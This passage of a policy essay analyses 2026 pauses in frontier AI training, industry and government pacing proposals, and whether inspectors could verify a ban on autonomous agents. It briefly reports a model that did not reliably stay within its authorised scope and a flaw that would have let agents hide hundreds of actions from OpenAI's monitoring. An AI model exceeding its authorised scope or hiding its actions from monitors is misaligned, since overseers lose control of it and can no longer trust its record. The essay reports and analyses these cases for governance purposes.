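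OpenAI nevertheless paused alone, in August and again in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and signs that OpenAI's Astra model might be dangerous at hacking. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The September pause began after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found.

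Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A developer has its own reasons to hold back such a product, since customers might sue or leave. These three decisions therefore fit the part of the game where d is high and restraint is in the developer's own interest, even without an agreement. They are weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if most of the harm fell on other people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

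Rivals were quickest to match the least demanding step, which was giving outside evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving them the same kind of access as employees, and asked for coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. He said that pacing didn't mean halting training. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the evaluators' access has fallen short of the promise, partly because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect.

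The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary White House accord with tech companies on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord set no limit on what the companies could build or sell.

Anthropic gave up more in November. The company delayed pretraining of its next model from November to at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. For the first 14 days, it also won't use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks would use up nearly half of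 a three-month lead.

Critics think the sacrifice is smaller than it looks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments will continue during the delay and make up some of the lost time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Over six model generations, the number he uses, it would add only 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 360 to 540.

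A slowdown may also suit whoever is ahead. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. That is a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to set the rules, but it doesn't show that the dangers are invented.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's November essay. The proposal calls for shared capability limits, with more safeguards before developers pass each one, so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. It names no verifier or penalty, and outsiders can't check the company's preferred measure because it depends on internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also plans to publish its progress on that measure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such figures before there is an agreement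 could increase the danger.

Google hadn't matched the delays. Freedom Bunker says that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Governments have done less than the companies. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An analyst in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says both would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on technology exports, and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while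 Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Pausing is cheaper than giving up agents

None of these developers has forgone agents. Within weeks of the September essay, OpenAI was selling its dots and Anthropic was selling its Duet agent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delays he announced postpone the next model but do not determine whether it will act autonomously.

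A firm in the two-firm game also loses far less by pausing temporarily than by giving up agents. With d at 2, a firm whose rival deploys agents earns 5 a year if it deploys them too and 2 if it holds back. It therefore loses about 0.35 by holding back for six weeks, and 3 every year by giving up agents. The events of 2026 therefore show that leading developers will accept delays of several weeks without a matching promise from every rival, but not whether a developer could survive by selling only tools, because none of them tried.

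### Could inspectors tell a tool from an agent?

An agreement not to deploy agents would be hard to enforce by inspecting models, since the same model can serve as either a tool or an agent. Inspectors would have to examine the surrounding software and what happens after the model answers. The model's developer sees only the requests and replies, which look the same whether a wholesaler's clerk reviews the recommended payments or the wholesaler's software makes them immediately.

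A program that sends each request two seconds after the last reply, day and night, probably has nobody approving its actions, but a program that summarises thousands of documents for someone to read later can have the same timing. If 50 of a developer's 1,000 business customers break the rule, a test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will flag 45 violators and about 48 innocent firms. Inspectors could visit all 93 and read their payment records, but a clerk's name on a payment doesn't prove that she considered the payment.

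Checks inside a developer's own systems are more promising. OpenAI's new monitoring already examines the actions its models take with tools, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. A developer with such a system could probably count the actions its models took without approval, and embedded evaluators could check the count. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Developers also can't monitor open-weight models that customers run on their own computers.

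Limits on what software may do are easier to check than a ban on agents. A bank could require a named person to authorise every payment above €500, and it wouldn't need to know what software had prepared the payment. Such limits work where actions pass through an institution that can refuse them. They wouldn't work for military drones, because an army can change the drones' software in secret.

Imperfect detection is enough if the penalty is large. With d at 2, an expected penalty above 3 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch 30 percent of violators, a fine above 10 meets that threshold.

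Rival states can't usually fine each other, but they can respond by deploying agents themselves. With d still at 2, a secret violator gets a payoff of 11 a month instead of 10 until its rival finds out, and 5 a month afterwards. Over a year, the violator comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than ten months. Inspectors would have to detect violations much faster if a few months of secret use could give the violator a permanent lead, because the rival's response would come too late.
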